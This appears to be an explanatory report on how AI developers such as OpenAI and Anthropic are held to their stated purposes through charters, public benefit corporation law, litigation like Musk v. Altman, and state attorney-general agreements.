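# Holding AI development to its stated purpose through regulation, boards and public accountability

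## What it means to hold a developer to a stated purpose

A developer's stated purpose is what the company says its work is for. A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the best known of them say they do it for the good of people at large. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. *Our structure* gives OpenAI's mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", where artificial general intelligence (AGI) means highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than humans. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote the responsible development of AI into its founding documents in 2021.

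The same companies need a great deal of money from investors who expect a return. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and in October 2025 turned it into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance a named public benefit against stockholders' interests. Anthropic has always been a PBC. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Investors, rivals and governments may all want something other than the stated purpose, and the people who run the company choose among these demands every day. Holding a developer to its purpose means making departures from it visible and ensuring that they have consequences for the company. How far anyone can do that depends first on where the developer wrote the purpose down.

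### Charter, policy and promise

The strongest place for a stated purpose is the corporate charter, the founding document that a company files with a state. Delaware, the legal home of both OpenAI and Anthropic, calls it a certificate of incorporation. Directors have legal duties toward the purpose in the charter, and they need a formal vote and a new filing to change it. If they ignore it, they can be sued, but only by someone with standing, the legal right to bring that claim. For a nonprofit, that is typically only the directors themselves and the state attorney general, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out.

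A published policy is weaker because the company writes it for itself, managers can usually replace it without asking anyone, and a breach of it is not automatically a breach of the directors' duties. Safety frameworks, in which developers set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them, are policies of this kind. So is the OpenAI Charter of 2018, despite its name. In it, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first.

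The later history of this pledge shows how a company policy differs from a term in its certificate of incorporation. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new PBC to adopt the OpenAI Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. But the pledge did not go into the certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the PBC legally, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the company's original plan. Six months later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published five new principles in a blog post, *Our principles* (2026), that leaves out the pledge. The closest it comes is an expectation that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before proceeding further. The post does not mention the Charter, so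 the 2025 agreement presumably still applies to the older text.

Public promises, made in mottos, speeches and interviews, are weaker commitments than policies. Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its investor prospectus in 2004. The motto was not legally binding, as ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) notes, and critics have accused the company of abandoning it. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "an obsession with safety and public benefit" that went back to the company's start. He may well mean it, but it is hard to imagine a court finding Anthropic in breach of that statement. Some developers also say that their commitments may change. In its public policy agenda, for example, OpenAI (2026) lists the safety laws it supports and adds that it expects its priorities to keep evolving.

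### How the wording moved

American charities file a yearly tax return, Form 990, one line of which asks for the organisation's mission. That line is not the corporate charter, though it is more than a slogan, since the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission and still deserves its tax exemption. The software developer Simon Willison collected the line from OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024. In the first, OpenAI gave its goal as advancing "digital intelligence" in whatever way was most likely to benefit "humanity as a whole", and described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also wanted to help the world build safe AI, to spread the benefits widely, and to share its plans openly as part of a larger community. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, found these changes afterwards:

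| Return for | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Dropped the sentence about a larger community and the open sharing of plans and capabilities |
| 2020 | Dropped "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | Replaced advancing digital intelligence with a mission to "build general-purpose artificial intelligence"; replaced helping the world build safe AI with developing and deploying it itself |
| 2022 | Added "safely", so that the AI "safely benefits humanity" |
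| 2024 | Cut everything except one sentence, on ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity |

The last cut to OpenAI's mission statement removed "safely" and the clause about financial return, which had survived every earlier revision. The new wording appears in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which Altman signed on 17 November 2025, less than three weeks after the reorganisation. In *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, takes the deletions as a sign that profit now ranks above the safety of the products. He also worries that, because neither the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit) nor the PBC now has a mission that mentions safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". In the *Fortune* article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (there were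 six wordings and five changes), Gioino (2026) reports OpenAI's answer that the words changed "to serve the same goal".

The chronology supports OpenAI. The word "safely" entered the mission line of its tax return only in 2022, so it was not an original commitment that the company later dropped, although the phrase "safe AI technology" had been there since 2016. The short sentence is also older than the long text it replaced. OpenAI used it in the 2018 Charter, and OpenAI (2019) repeated it when announcing the for-profit subsidiary, adding "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". In an earlier letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) cites the same wording from the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, as amended on 23 April 2020. The tax returns for 2020 to 2023 therefore included language about safety that the purpose clause quoted from the binding articles lacked, and deleting it from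 the return did not change that clause. The phrase "safely benefits humanity" still appears further down in the 2024 return, in the description of the year's work.

Ebrahim's practical worry still holds, because it applies to the charter too. Directors who must ensure "benefit" can defend almost any product as beneficial. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* proposed spelling out in the PBC's charter what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. The lost clause about money may be the more telling deletion. In eight tax filings, OpenAI had described itself as free of the need for a financial return. By the time it dropped this description, its conduct had already changed. Its investors held ordinary stock, which would have made the description difficult to defend.

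Anthropic, which is not a charity and files no such return, states its purpose in its certificate of incorporation. Willison (2026) compares the versions that Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the State of Delaware. In 2021 the company's purpose was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions replace the three kinds of improvement with "the long term benefit of humanity", and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale, keeps that wording. The newer phrase is broader and has a longer horizon, which gives directors more discretion. Anthropic seems to intend this, since its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the purpose as giving the board "legal latitude". Neither version contains the word "safe", so Ebrahim's complaint about OpenAI also applies to Anthropic's charter,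 where "responsibly" is the only word a critic could rely on.

### Capability progress and progress toward the purpose

OpenAI's tax returns for 2021 to 2023 described its mission as building AI. Its articles of incorporation and the OpenAI Charter described the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits people, and OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this. These aims differ because capability progress, meaning improvement in what AI systems can do, is not the same as progress toward the stated purpose. Not For Private Gain concludes that under some conditions OpenAI's mission might require it not to compete. A rule that delays a powerful model could therefore serve the purpose while slowing capability progress. Anthropic's charter leaves less room for this because it makes developing advanced AI part of the purpose. A pause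 could count as responsible development, but giving up the work altogether would be harder to reconcile with the text.

Developers reply that they must build leading AI systems to serve their stated purpose. OpenAI argued in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge because advocacy for policy and safety would not be enough. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, say that alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, is so difficult that their researchers will need AI systems to help solve it, and they name an automated AI researcher as a main goal. They also favour an international body that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed" so that safety can keep pace. These two positions are compatible, but there is a danger that a company will treat every gain in capability as a gain for its mission, which would make it impossible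 to show that the company had failed.

### Why purposes slip

A developer can be sincere about its purpose and still move away from it. Economists would begin with the principal-agent problem, in which a principal hands a task to an agent who has their own interests and knows more about the work than the principal can find out. Shareholders have this problem with managers and deal with it, imperfectly, by voting, suing and selling their shares. OpenAI declared in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which means it must act in humanity's interest, but humanity cannot use any of these methods to enforce that duty.

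In the abstract of a paper, posted on LexBlog, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard write that OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from investors who want profit, then let self-appointed individuals decide how much of it to sacrifice. Managers in such a company serve two principals who want different things, and can excuse failing one by pointing to the other.

Nobody can write a contract that specifies what a developer must do in every case, though such a contract would solve the problem. OpenAI's stop-and-assist pledge gave as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance of the rival project succeeding within two years, and left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements". Someone still has to estimate that chance and decide which rivals count as safety-conscious. If the developer does this itself, the pledge binds it about as tightly as it wishes. A contract can also make permanent a caution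 that later seems mistaken. OpenAI once hesitated to release the weights (the trained numerical values) of GPT-2, an early language model, and Altman now calls that worry misplaced.

Decisions made in such gaps can add up to mission drift, in which an organisation's conduct or wording gradually moves away from its stated purpose. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter builds on an account by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who call the process "amoral drift". In their account, a bidder offers to buy a "clean" company and raise its profits by making it "dirty". Suppose one shareholder would pay $1,000 to prevent the damage, while the bid would earn her $50. She would refuse if the decision were hers alone. But if she has one chance in a million of casting the deciding vote, refusing is worth a tenth of a cent to her and accepting is worth $50, so she sells, as do others who feel the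 same way. Directors who foresee this adopt the dirty strategy themselves to keep control. They also tend to believe that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value, so the drift occurs even without a bidder.

The chapter argues that AI companies guarded against the wrong people, because the pressure comes from "superstakeholders", whom protections against ordinary shareholders do not restrain. These are employees paid partly in shares and suppliers, such as Microsoft, with a stake in future profits. That seems right for the years when both companies were private. Anthropic now has public shareholders too, though its founders arranged to keep just over half of the general stockholder vote, which makes a hostile bid much less of a threat.

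Founders who fear drift need a credible commitment, a promise that others can believe because breaking it would be difficult or would hurt whoever made it. Anthropic wanted a legal design that could "commit the company to safety and responsibility" while still allowing profits, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). But a promise that is hard to break is also hard to correct. Altman's fifth principle, "adaptability", favours correction, with OpenAI promising to update its positions as it learns and to be open about when, how and why its principles change. That is a reasonable policy for an unpredictable technology, but it commits OpenAI only to disclosing changes and doesn't limit what they can be.

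### Five requirements

Any mechanism for holding a developer to its purpose, whether a statute, a board or a lawsuit, needs five things: a purpose specific enough to check, someone who can see what the developer does, someone with the power to decide, a penalty, and a safeguard against rewriting the rule. A gap in any one can make the other four ineffective.

A stated purpose such as "benefits all of humanity" gives an overseer very little to check. Public benefit is much harder to measure than profit, as ABC News observes, particularly when company leaders present AI as the cure for most human problems. A rule that no model goes on sale until a particular committee has approved its test results is far narrower and might not serve the purpose at all, but anyone with the records can tell whether the company obeyed it.

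Somebody has to get those records. OpenAI's new mission statement appeared in a return signed more than ten months after the end of the year it covered, and became public only because charities' returns are public. The old versions of Anthropic's charter reached readers because one person asked Delaware for copies. Test results, or a decision to shorten a safety review, are much harder for outsiders to see than this wording, which was on file with a government.

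Ebrahim saw the deletion but could only write about it. The power to decide means being able to stop a release or dismiss a director, and it is most valuable when the people who hold it do not answer to those they overrule. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the PBC. But when the reorganisation took effect, the two boards had the same members with one exception, and both Ebrahim and Not For Private Gain doubt that directors can oversee themselves.

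How well a penalty deters depends on its size multiplied by the chance of incurring it. A $1 million fine that a company has a one-in-ten chance of paying will deter only breaches worth less than $100,000 to it. A charity that abandons its mission risks losing its tax exemption, a heavier penalty than the embarrassment a company risks by abandoning a motto.

A developer that can amend a rule at will can change it instead of breaking it. An organisation's officers choose the wording of the mission on its tax return, and OpenAI's officers changed theirs five times in nine returns. Changing the PBC's mission is harder. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI must first give the two attorneys general 21 days' notice, which gives them time to object before the new wording takes effect but not a veto. Stronger protection would prevent either managers or investors from changing the purpose alone,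 and whether a company can arrange that depends largely on its legal form.

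## Legal forms that write a purpose into a company

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can support good causes only if they can justify doing so as serving the stockholders, at least in the long run. AI developers who wanted a firmer commitment have used two other legal forms: the charity, a nonprofit whose assets must serve a public purpose, and the public benefit corporation (PBC). OpenAI now combines them. The main difference is that a PBC's directors weigh the financial interests of the stockholders who own it against its purpose, while a charity has no owners whose investment must be weighed.

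### Assets held for a charitable purpose

A charity may earn profits, pay its staff well and own companies, but it may not distribute its profits or assets to the people who run or fund it. If it closes, its remaining assets must go to another charitable use.

These rules protect a charity's money better than its conduct. Directors can usually sell an asset if they get a fair price and spend the proceeds on the purpose. A charity that runs soup kitchens loses little by selling a van on those terms. But OpenAI's charity controlled a company that was trying to build AGI, and it is hard to say what sum would buy the same influence over how AGI turns out. Section 363 of Delaware's PBC law does forbid a nonprofit without stock, such as OpenAI's charity, from merging with a PBC, so OpenAI could not simply merge the charity into the new company.

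Typically, only a charity's directors and the state attorney general have standing to enforce its purpose, and there are good reasons for this. The people a charity serves are usually too numerous and too loosely defined to sue, and if anyone could sue, charities would spend their donations on lawyers. But if the directors are the problem, enforcement depends on an elected official with many other duties. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did act on OpenAI, and obtained the restructuring agreements of 2025. California's Corporations Code loosens the rule slightly by letting the attorney general authorize a private person, called a relator, to bring the case.

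Donors generally lose their say over a gift once they have made it. A donor may have a stronger claim if they can show that the gift created a charitable trust, in which someone holds property and may use it only for a stated charitable purpose. Elon Musk tried to show this about his gifts to OpenAI.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk founded OpenAI with Altman, Greg Brockman and the engineer Ilya Sutskever, and gave it $38 million in its first years. He left the board in 2018 and launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In August 2024 he sued in federal court in California, claiming that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit venture into a moneymaking one, and had unjustly enriched themselves. Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk also accused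 Microsoft of aiding the breach with its $10 billion investment in 2023.

Musk wanted Altman off OpenAI's board, the for-profit structure unwound and $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust. As Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, Musk first had to show that a trust existed, and he relied on what he, Altman and Brockman had written and said to one another around OpenAI's formation. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. In Altman and Brockman's account, Musk had demanded control, stopped paying when they refused, and sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had a rival company to promote.

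The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos. He questioned Brockman about a journal entry that called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out.

Musk's case against OpenAI depended on whether he had sued in time. A claim for breach of charitable trust had to be brought within three years, so Musk, who sued on 5 August 2024, had to show a breach that he could not have sued over before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had ended in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on investors' profits. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to end the case early on this point because the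 two sides disagreed about the facts, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, which was the first question on the verdict form and the only one they answered. Their finding was advisory, because judges decide claims of this type, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She had been hearing evidence on remedies when the verdict came in. Musk's damages expert had attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's gifts.

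So no court has decided whether OpenAI's founders created a charitable trust, whether anyone broke it, or what the remedy would be. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said the verdict established that OpenAI is a "mission-driven organization", which goes well beyond what the jury found. Molo called the evidence of a breach "quite strong" and told the Daily Journal that he planned to appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when the time limit expired is a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. Appeal courts seldom overturn such findings. Even a successful appeal would first reopen the question of timing, and the rest of the case would still have to be decided.

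Time limits on lawsuits make mission drift especially hard to challenge. A court may find that a suit over the first small step is premature, and that one filed after the change is unmistakable is too late. Musk lost because he sued too late. Attorneys general have more time. In California, the Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust.

### The duty to balance

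Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit corporation as a for-profit corporation that is "intended to produce a public benefit" and to operate responsibly and sustainably. The company must name one or more specific public benefits in its certificate of incorporation. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people or interests other than the stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit.

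No provision ranks the three or sets a minimum for any of them. Few decisions by a competent board fail the test in Section 365, under which a director who balances the three has met their duties if the decision was informed, the director had no conflict of interest, and the decision was not such that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

When a PBC's safety team reports troubling test results for a new model, the law leaves the directors to choose between delaying the launch and going ahead, and it protects either decision if they have read the report and discussed it carefully. If they postpone the launch by six months and this costs the company several billion dollars, a stockholder who sues over the lost revenue will almost certainly lose. If they launch on schedule because a competitor is about to release its own model, someone who sues over the neglected public benefit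 will probably lose as well.

This protection for the cautious board is the best argument for the form. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Barbara Ortutay of the Associated Press the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, Gadinis said, but Musk's offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties to stockholders. Directors of a PBC could have taken other considerations into account. If a reckless competitor offered a high price for an AI company organized as a PBC, its directors could likewise refuse without pretending to hold out for more money. This gives founders who care about their purpose real freedom to protect it, but does nothing to hold them to it if they stop caring.

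Directors also face little personal risk if they get the balance wrong. Many Delaware corporations' certificates free directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal ones or those made in bad faith. Under section 365, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise, and merely owning the company's stock is not normally a conflict. A successful plaintiff might get a court order to stop or reverse a decision, but is unlikely to collect anything from the directors who made it. Founders who want a stricter rule can write a certificate that treats a failure to balance as a breach of loyalty.

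### What stockholders learn, and when they can sue

At least every two years, a Delaware PBC must give its stockholders a statement about its public benefit and the people its conduct affects. Section 366 requires the statement to include the objectives the board has set, the standards it has adopted for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company met the objectives. Because the board chooses both the objectives and the standards, it could measure benefit by the number of people who use the company's product, which would make a growing company look more beneficial every year. Delaware does not require the company to publish the statement or have anyone outside check it, although a company can commit to both in its certificate or bylaws.

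A stockholder who dislikes what the statement contains can sue only with a large enough holding. Section 367 requires plaintiffs suing to enforce the balancing duty to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the plaintiffs need 2% or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. According to a corporate law casebook on H2O, an open textbook platform, stockholders of an ordinary corporation need no minimum holding to bring a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf.

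Anthropic's share sale shows how much difference the second test makes. On 19 November 2026, its first day of trading, the shares closed at $97.17, according to Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company*. That price valued the company at $1.3 trillion, as Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, reported, so a 2% holding would have cost about $26 billion. The $2 million test is far lower and therefore applies:

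$2,000,000 ÷ $97.17 = 20,582.5, or 20,583 whole shares.

At the announced offering price of $83.00 (Anthropic, 2026), plaintiffs would have needed 24,097 shares. The higher the share price on the day they file, the fewer shares they need. Stockholders can combine their holdings, so 206 people with 100 shares each would have been enough at the first day's closing price.

Six months earlier, when Anthropic was still private, investors had valued it at $965 billion. Only the 2% test applied then, so shareholders needed about $19 billion in stock to sue. Going public cut that requirement by a factor of nearly ten thousand. OpenAI was unlisted and valued at $852 billion at the time of the Musk verdict, so shareholders would have needed about $17 billion in stock to sue over its balancing duty. The OpenAI Foundation holds far more than that, with about a quarter of the company, but it can replace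 the directors without going to court.

A user of Claude, a worker who loses a job to it or a member of the public can do nothing under this provision, however badly the company has treated the public benefit. Under section 365, directors also owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the benefit. The PBC law gives the attorney general no role. Someone harmed by a product can still use other laws, such as those on negligence or consumer protection, but those apply to every company, whatever its stated purpose.

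A member of the public with $2 million could buy the shares needed to sue, but a stockholder who brings a derivative suit must generally have owned stock when the disputed decision was made. The bigger difficulty is that stockholders may have little motive to sue, because enforcing the benefit may reduce their profits. Some might sue anyway. A pension fund that owns part of nearly every large company could lose more on its other holdings from an AI disaster than it would gain from one developer's faster growth. But stockholders can also use the same section to sue directors for putting too much weight on humanity and too little on dividends, and the ownership threshold also protects directors from such suits by stockholders who own too little.

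### How PBCs have behaved

Evidence on whether the legal form changes conduct is sparse, and most of it concerns companies very different from AI developers. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), by the law professor J. Haskell Murray, found that fewer than one in ten of the early benefit corporations it checked in several states had produced the reports their statutes required. Those companies were mostly small and faced weak or no penalties for not reporting, so the figure is better evidence of how companies treat unenforced reporting duties than of what a large listed company with securities lawyers would do.

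Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon found in *The Future or Fancy?* (2021) that conventional venture capital firms were putting substantial money into PBCs. Because these firms want high returns, their investments suggest that they did not expect the public benefit to cost them much. The finding does not show whether they were right, and neither study makes the most important comparison, between the decisions of PBCs and those of similar ordinary companies.

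No Delaware court appears to have held directors liable for neglecting the benefit named in their certificate. PBCs may have kept their promises, but the threshold for suing, the leniency of section 365 and the motives of stockholders would probably have prevented such rulings even if many PBCs had broken them.

There are few listed PBCs, and all are much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI. Ortutay names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, which became a PBC in 2021, eight years after going public. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, says the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. These companies provide little evidence of how a PBC would act then, since a seller of glasses, for example, seldom has to choose between its purpose and very large profits.

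### Leaving the form

A company can also stop being a PBC. When the Delaware General Assembly created the form in 2013, it made both leaving and entering it difficult. A PBC needed the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding shares to leave. An ordinary corporation needed 90% to become a PBC, though legislators soon lowered that to two-thirds. Stockholders who opposed a conversion into a PBC could demand appraisal, in which the company buys them out at a value set by a court. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still included "votes required" and appraisal rights in the heading of section 363.

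Delaware repealed those rules in 2020, and section 363 now contains only the ban on mergers with nonprofits. A company can now leave the form by an ordinary amendment to its certificate, which the board proposes and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock approve, unless the certificate requires a larger vote. The lower voting threshold made it easier for established companies to adopt the form, and Veeva did so the next year. It also ended the power of a minority with just over a third of the vote to stop a majority from leaving. The same legislation extended section 367, which had covered only derivative suits, to every kind of lawsuit over the balancing duty.

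At Anthropic, this leaves the decision largely to the founders, whose special share carries 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). Under the default rule, outside investors could not force the company to drop its PBC status without the founders, while the founders could outvote all other stockholders to drop it if the board had proposed the change. Because the board must act first, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the board, would matter more than anything in the PBC law.

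Musk set up his own AI company, xAI, in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, which has its own version of the law. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had ended that status by May 2024, less than three months after Musk filed his first lawsuit against OpenAI, in a California state court, accusing it of putting profit ahead of humanity. The change at xAI took more than a year to become widely known, which shows how quietly a developer can take a public purpose out of its legal form. Musk's inconsistency has no bearing on whether OpenAI broke a promise. If xAI had been a charity, its directors could not have freed its assets from their purpose by amending a certificate, and they would have had to deal with an attorney general.

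## State attorneys general and the OpenAI agreement

OpenAI could not drop its public purpose as quietly as xAI did, because a charity controlled it and two state officials supervised the charity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had authority, because a California law on charitable trustees covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. Unlike Musk in his lawsuit, neither official had to show that a particular gift had created a trust.

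### From the 2024 plan to the 2025 agreements

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of its business. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have owned a minority of the shares, worth about $30 billion according to press reports, with no more power than any other minority stockholder. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the plan would also have ended nearly all oversight of the business by attorneys general, who supervise charities but not the companies in which charities own shares.

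Jennings had opened a review on 9 October 2024, after early news of the plan. She hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and disclosed the review in a brief in Musk's case, as Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported. In January 2025 Bonta asked OpenAI how it intended to transfer assets out of the charity, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). In May OpenAI reversed itself and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings's office attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Musk's lawsuit and public criticism were also pressuring OpenAI, so the officials may not deserve all the credit.

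Unlike OpenAI's other critics, Attorneys General Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware could offer the company a promise not to oppose its restructuring. Either could have asked a court to stop the transaction if they thought the charity was giving up too much, and investors are wary of a company whose structure a judge might undo. In October 2025 Bonta and Jennings each agreed not to object, and OpenAI made 20 commitments in return.

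Both officials presented the result as a success. Jennings said the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security". Bonta said his office had secured concessions that ensure "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Not For Private Gain agreed that the terms were a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan, but judged them worse than OpenAI's previous structure. Under that structure, the charity managed the business, the mission outranked profit in every decision, and the charity was to govern AGI and receive all profits above a cap on investors' returns. The charity gave up the cap and most of its control, and received a 26% stake in the PBC, then worth about $130 billion.

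### What OpenAI promised

According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the OpenAI Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or create new stock that votes on directors. These rights last as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N stock, which its board may choose to give up.

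Other stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, holders of about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to support it (66.7 ÷ 74 = 0.90). Even then, the Foundation would choose the replacement, so investors could remove a director they thought too cautious but could not easily install one of their own.

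The most unusual commitment is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, which requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". Unlike directors of an ordinary PBC, OpenAI's directors may not weigh troubling test results against the revenue they would lose by delaying a launch. A director who wants to launch for the money can still invoke OpenAI's argument that it must stay at the cutting edge to serve its mission, so the rule constrains the reasons directors give more than the decisions they make. The agreement also leaves "safety and security" largely undefined, and Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions in which profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

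The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can require protective measures, including halting a release, even when the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own policies would allow it. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC is supposed to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The chair, Zico Kolter, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He cannot be a director of the PBC, but he can attend all its board meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly receive.

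The agreement does not bar the committee's other members from sitting on the PBC's board. When Kolter joined in 2024, OpenAI listed Bret Taylor among the committee's members, and Taylor now chairs both boards. The Foundation also has a financial reason to favour growth, because it holds a warrant that will give it more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The Foundation's original 26% stake, worth $130 billion, implied a value of $500 billion for the whole company, so a tenfold rise would mean roughly $5 trillion, before counting any new shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee toward speed. The incentive is weaker than a personal stake would be, because the extra shares would go to the charity and not to its directors.

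The PBC must also supply the Foundation, free of charge, with the staff, research, AI models and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

The agreement goes further than Delaware's PBC law by requiring a public report on progress toward the mission at least once a year. Senior PBC managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. Bonta must receive 21 days' notice before a change to the PBC's mission, a change of control, a material weakening of the Foundation's special stock, or a move of the headquarters out of California. The 21 days start only once he has all the material facts, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The notice clause does not require OpenAI to warn him that a model has become dangerous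 or that a test has gone wrong, but he is entitled to "timely information about its operations" for the regular meetings.

Another clause commits OpenAI to keep taking measures that reduce risks to teenagers, but it sets no standard for judging whether those measures work. Bonta had discussed children's safety with Altman a month earlier, after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that he left the discussion "encouraged".

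Under California Attorney General Rob Bonta's agreement with OpenAI, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and it sets no fines. If OpenAI broke a term, Bonta would have to ask a judge for an order, or argue that his promise not to object to the reorganisation no longer held because OpenAI had given him inaccurate information. Undoing the reorganisation after investors had put in many more billions would be drastic, and OpenAI's managers probably do not expect it.

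### The first year

Campaign groups have done most of the public checking. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed all 20 commitments. Staff at two advocacy organisations, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, wrote the assessment, and they consider the reorganisation "a major loss for the public". They rated OpenAI compliant on five commitments and potentially noncompliant on three. On eight they presumed compliance because they had no public information suggesting a breach, so those ratings reflect outsiders' limited access to information as much as OpenAI's conduct. The table gives their ratings of the main terms and what else is known.

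| Commitment | Campaigners' rating, September 2026 | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints and can remove PBC directors | Compliant | Foundation still holds its Class N stock |
| PBC publishes the OpenAI Charter | Compliant | Charter is still online, including the stop-and-assist pledge |
| Safety decisions consider only the mission | Potentially noncompliant | Rule is in the certificate; how directors apply it is not public |
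| SSC has an approval right by contract | Presumed compliant | Contract is not public |
| SSC can halt releases | Compliant | Chair testified to two formal requests for delay |
| PBC supplies the Foundation with resources | Potentially noncompliant | Contract is not public; no known staff for oversight |
| Second nonprofit-only director within a year | To be determined | Met in September 2026 |
| Majority of PBC directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Altman is the only director from management; several others have business ties |
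| Public report at least annually | To be determined | None appears to have come out by early December 2026 |
| Regular meetings with attorneys general | Presumed compliant | Nothing about the meetings is public |
| 21 days' notice of structural changes | Presumed compliant | No known event has required notice |

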